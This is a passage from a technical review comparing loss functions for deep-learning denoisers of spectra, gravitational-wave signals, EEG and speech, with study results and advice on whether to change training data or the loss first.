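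*Emergent Denoising of SDSS Galaxy Spectra Through Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2025) compares squared error and L1 loss in otherwise identical networks. Squared error left noticeably larger residuals when the noise had frequent outliers, and L1 did just as well with Gaussian noise. The comparison did not vary the type of signal.

### Losses with extra terms

Other studies add a term to the loss for a part of the signal that MSE neglects. Chatterjee, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Extraction of Binary Black Hole Gravitational Wave Signals from Detector Data*, wanted to recover the quiet early part of a merger signal, which contributes little to MSE. From the MSE they subtracted a similarity score, which in its simplest form is

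$$T=\frac{\sum_i \hat{x}_i x_i}{\sum_i \hat{x}_i^2+\sum_i x_i^2-\sum_i \hat{x}_i x_i},$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the output and $x$ the clean signal. Unlike cosine similarity, this score falls when the output has the right shape but the wrong size. In the four-peak example, an output without the unfamiliar peak scores $1.45/1.70\approx0.85$. Later in training, the team averaged $T$ with steeper versions, one of which gives the same output only 0.15.

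On 3,000 simulated signals in Gaussian noise, the new loss improved the agreement with the true waveforms by about 12% at SNRs of 6 to 10 and by about 2% at 12 to 15. The new loss had its own training schedule, which lowered the learning rate in stages and eventually gave quiet parts of the signal more weight. Some of the gain may therefore come from the schedule.

Chatterjee and colleagues added unfamiliar artificial glitches to some recordings, and the network removed them. Removing glitches is necessary in a merger search, but this result suggests that the network might also remove an unfamiliar astrophysical signal of similar shape. They report this test only for the new loss, so it cannot show whether a network trained with MSE would have behaved differently.

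For Raman spectra, *Convolution Network with Custom Loss Function* adds a second MSE term to the loss, computed only around the tallest peak and multiplied by a weight $\alpha$. The study trained networks with $\alpha$ set to 0, 1, 10, 50 and 100, and scored each by multiplying its SNR improvement over the whole spectrum by its SNR improvement around that peak. The score rose up to $\alpha=50$ and then levelled off. One of the score's two factors measures the region that the new term favours, so some improvement was likely.

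The effective weight is larger than $\alpha$ because each MSE is averaged over its own region. If $\alpha=50$ and the peak covers 13 of 600 points, an error at a point in the peak counts about 2,300 times as much as an equal error anywhere else, including at smaller peaks.

The loss comparison used simulated spectra. The study then tested the network with $\alpha=50$ on a real polymer and a cancer cell, neither of which was in its training data, and the network preserved their features well. This is good evidence that random training spectra help with unfamiliar substances. But this test compared the network with conventional smoothing filters, not with the plain-MSE network, so it does not show whether the extra loss term helped.

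*Attention U-Net for all-sky continuous gravitational wave searches* (2025) averages the error separately over signal pixels and background pixels, so that the much larger background does not dominate training. Weighting two such averages equally for the three-peak pattern would make each peak point count about 32 times as much as an empty one. The clean training signal defines the two regions, so this loss also does not protect kinds of signal absent from training.

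Combining losses can work better than replacing one with another. *IC-U-Net* (2021) describes a network for EEG recordings trained with losses based on the signal's amplitude, its first and second rates of change, and its frequencies. The amplitude loss worked best alone, but combining all four gave the lowest MSE. These are overall errors on simulated signals, so they would not reveal whether the network suppressed an unfamiliar feature.

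OASIS, the spectrum-analysis system of Young and colleagues, also benefited from composite losses. Replacing the usual combination of cross-entropy and MSE with a loss that gives the network a smooth signal near each true peak raised the share of true peaks found from 88.9% to 93.2% at their chosen settings, and from 83.1% to 91.7% at the strictest ones. Switching from squared errors to higher powers once a prediction was close reduced the test MSE for peak widths by 21%, but reduced the error in peak heights by less than 1%.

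Their results also show why an engineer should not choose a loss by average error alone. When they varied the smoothness penalties for estimating the baseline, the test MSE ranged from $6.21\times10^{-4}$ to $1.01\times10^{-3}$. The network with the lowest test MSE handled overlapping peaks badly because its estimated baseline oscillated beneath them, so they chose a network with a test MSE of $8.03\times10^{-4}$ instead.

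Young and colleagues tested the finished system on unfamiliar signals. It found all 18 peaks in a real Raman spectrum, although no training spectrum had more than 11. It also removed sharp, spark-like artefacts, a kind absent from the training data, from a fluorescence spectrum. Young and colleagues did not repeat these tests with the simpler losses, so the results don't show how much of this success came from the losses and how much from the varied training spectra.

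### When the loss rewards leftover noise

Sometimes the fault comes from a mismatch between the loss and the training targets. Noise2Noise needs two recordings of the same signal with independent noise, which are rarely available for natural speech. Engineers can instead take a recording that is already noisy, $s+n_1$, add more noise $n_2$, and train the network to recover $s+n_1$. The input and the target then both contain $n_1$, so their noise is not independent and the argument for Noise2Noise no longer applies.

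Maciejewski and Cornell (2026), in *Exploiting Noise Inseparability for Weakly-Supervised Discriminative Speech Denoising Using Noisy Targets*, work out what this training rewards. They assume that the network can separate speech from noise but cannot tell $n_1$ from $n_2$, because both are the same kind of noise. It can then only scale the two together, so its output is $s+\lambda(n_1+n_2)$. If the two noises are uncorrelated, the squared error is

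$$(1-\lambda)^2|n_1|^2+\lambda^2|n_2|^2,$$

which is smallest at

$$\lambda=\frac{|n_1|^2}{|n_1|^2+|n_2|^2}.$$

When the two noises are equally strong, $\lambda$ is one half. The network then scores best by leaving half the noise amplitude in the output, and more training data of the same kind would not change this.

Their remedy is a network with a second output that estimates the added noise $n_2$. This output also contains a scaled copy of $n_1+n_2$. The training loss scales both outputs to contain the same amount of $n_2$, so subtracting one from the other cancels the noise and leaves the speech.

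Halving the noise amplitude improves the signal-to-distortion ratio by 6 dB. In tests with two equally scaled noises, the ordinary network stayed below that limit, gaining 3.5 to 5.1 dB, while the two-output network gained 7.3 to 9.1 dB. The two-output network's advantage was largest on recordings with only one noise, where it gained 8.3 dB and the ordinary network gained 2.4 dB. A network trained on clean targets still did much better, at 15.2 dB.

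Mixing clean and noisy targets can also make restoration worse, because the two kinds of target train the network to give different outputs for similar inputs. With 10% clean and 90% noisy targets, the ordinary network gained only 1.9 dB. Discarding the noisy targets raised the gain to 13.8 dB, slightly more than the 13.4 dB of the two-output network trained on the mixture.

The two-output method helped more when Maciejewski and Cornell had no clean speech from the environment of interest. On real recordings from places like cafés and buses, it raised an automatic quality score from 1.45 to 2.46, while the best ordinary network reached 1.89. But a speech recogniser made errors on 28.2% of words in the processed recordings, compared with 25.4% in the unprocessed ones. The tests covered new recording conditions but only speech, so they don't show how the method handles unfamiliar kinds of signal.

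### The closest thing to a direct demonstration

None of these comparisons includes a network that keeps only characteristic peaks under one loss and restores the full signal under another. Akesbi's second experiment comes closest. There, a U-Net already trained with L1 was trained further with a loss based only on the regions from which the recognition system extracts peaks. This loss penalises both false and missing peaks, with an adjustable share of the penalty for false ones.

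| Network | PSNR (dB) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No denoising | 23.2 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| L1 only | 26.9 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Peak loss, 70% of penalty on false peaks | 24.0 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Peak loss, 90% of penalty on false peaks | 23.0 | 0.47 | 0.22 |

With the new loss, the network kept fewer peaks but selected them more reliably. At the 90% setting, the denoised spectrogram was no closer overall to the clean one than the unprocessed spectrogram was. Denoising did more damage when the noise was light, lowering the peak signal-to-noise ratio from 29.2 dB to 23.1 dB.

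Changing the loss alone can turn a network that improves the whole signal into one that keeps mainly the peaks it predicts with high confidence. This is not yet evidence of template matching, because the lost peaks came from ordinary music like that used in training, and Akesbi did not test whether unfamiliar peaks were lost more often than familiar ones. Showing template matching directly would require running the added-signal test on both networks.

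In an earlier attempt, Akesbi used L1 on the same mostly empty regions. The network learned to output zeros, and the next step extracted no peaks. This is expected because L1 trains a network to output the median, which is zero when every point is more likely to be empty than not.

### Which remedy to try first

The training signals are the best thing to change first. If they never contain a peak at position 65, no reconstruction loss rewards the network for restoring one. In the photograph experiment, too, the data had a much larger effect than the loss for smartphone noise. If the network adds false peaks, training it with more varied noise may fix the problem. Young and colleagues found that a network trained only with strong Gaussian noise tended to add small, sharp peaks to real spectra, and that adding irregular noise to the training made it more conservative.

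Training on more varied signals reduces accuracy only slightly when the noise is weak, but it can make the denoiser much less sensitive to familiar peaks when the noise is strong. Adding new data to the old is safer than replacing it. When Shang and colleagues trained networks on smartphone photos instead of artificial noise, the L1 network lost nearly 16 dB on strong Gaussian noise and the others lost 5.4 to 6.8 dB.

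If the training signals already include peaks of the right kind and the network still loses them, the loss is the next thing to change. Akesbi's U-Net did only 0.2 dB worse with L1 than with squared error, but 2.9 to 3.9 dB worse with the peak loss. Weighting peaks more heavily can also increase the error. In the earlier example, a weight of 10 raises the gain from 0.44 to 0.66, but it more than doubles the average MSE, from 0.0041 to 0.0091, and makes the average output at empty points nearly five times as large. The engineer should therefore start with a small weight and repeat the noise-only test.

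Changing both makes sense when neither change alone is enough, or when the four-version comparison shows a joint effect. An engineer who only needs a working denoiser can change everything at once, as the SWOT team did, but won't learn which changes were necessary and may lose accuracy to a change that wasn't needed. Shang and colleagues trained each network in about 16 minutes on one consumer graphics card. At that speed, the full comparison, with five starts for each of the four versions, would take between five and six hours.
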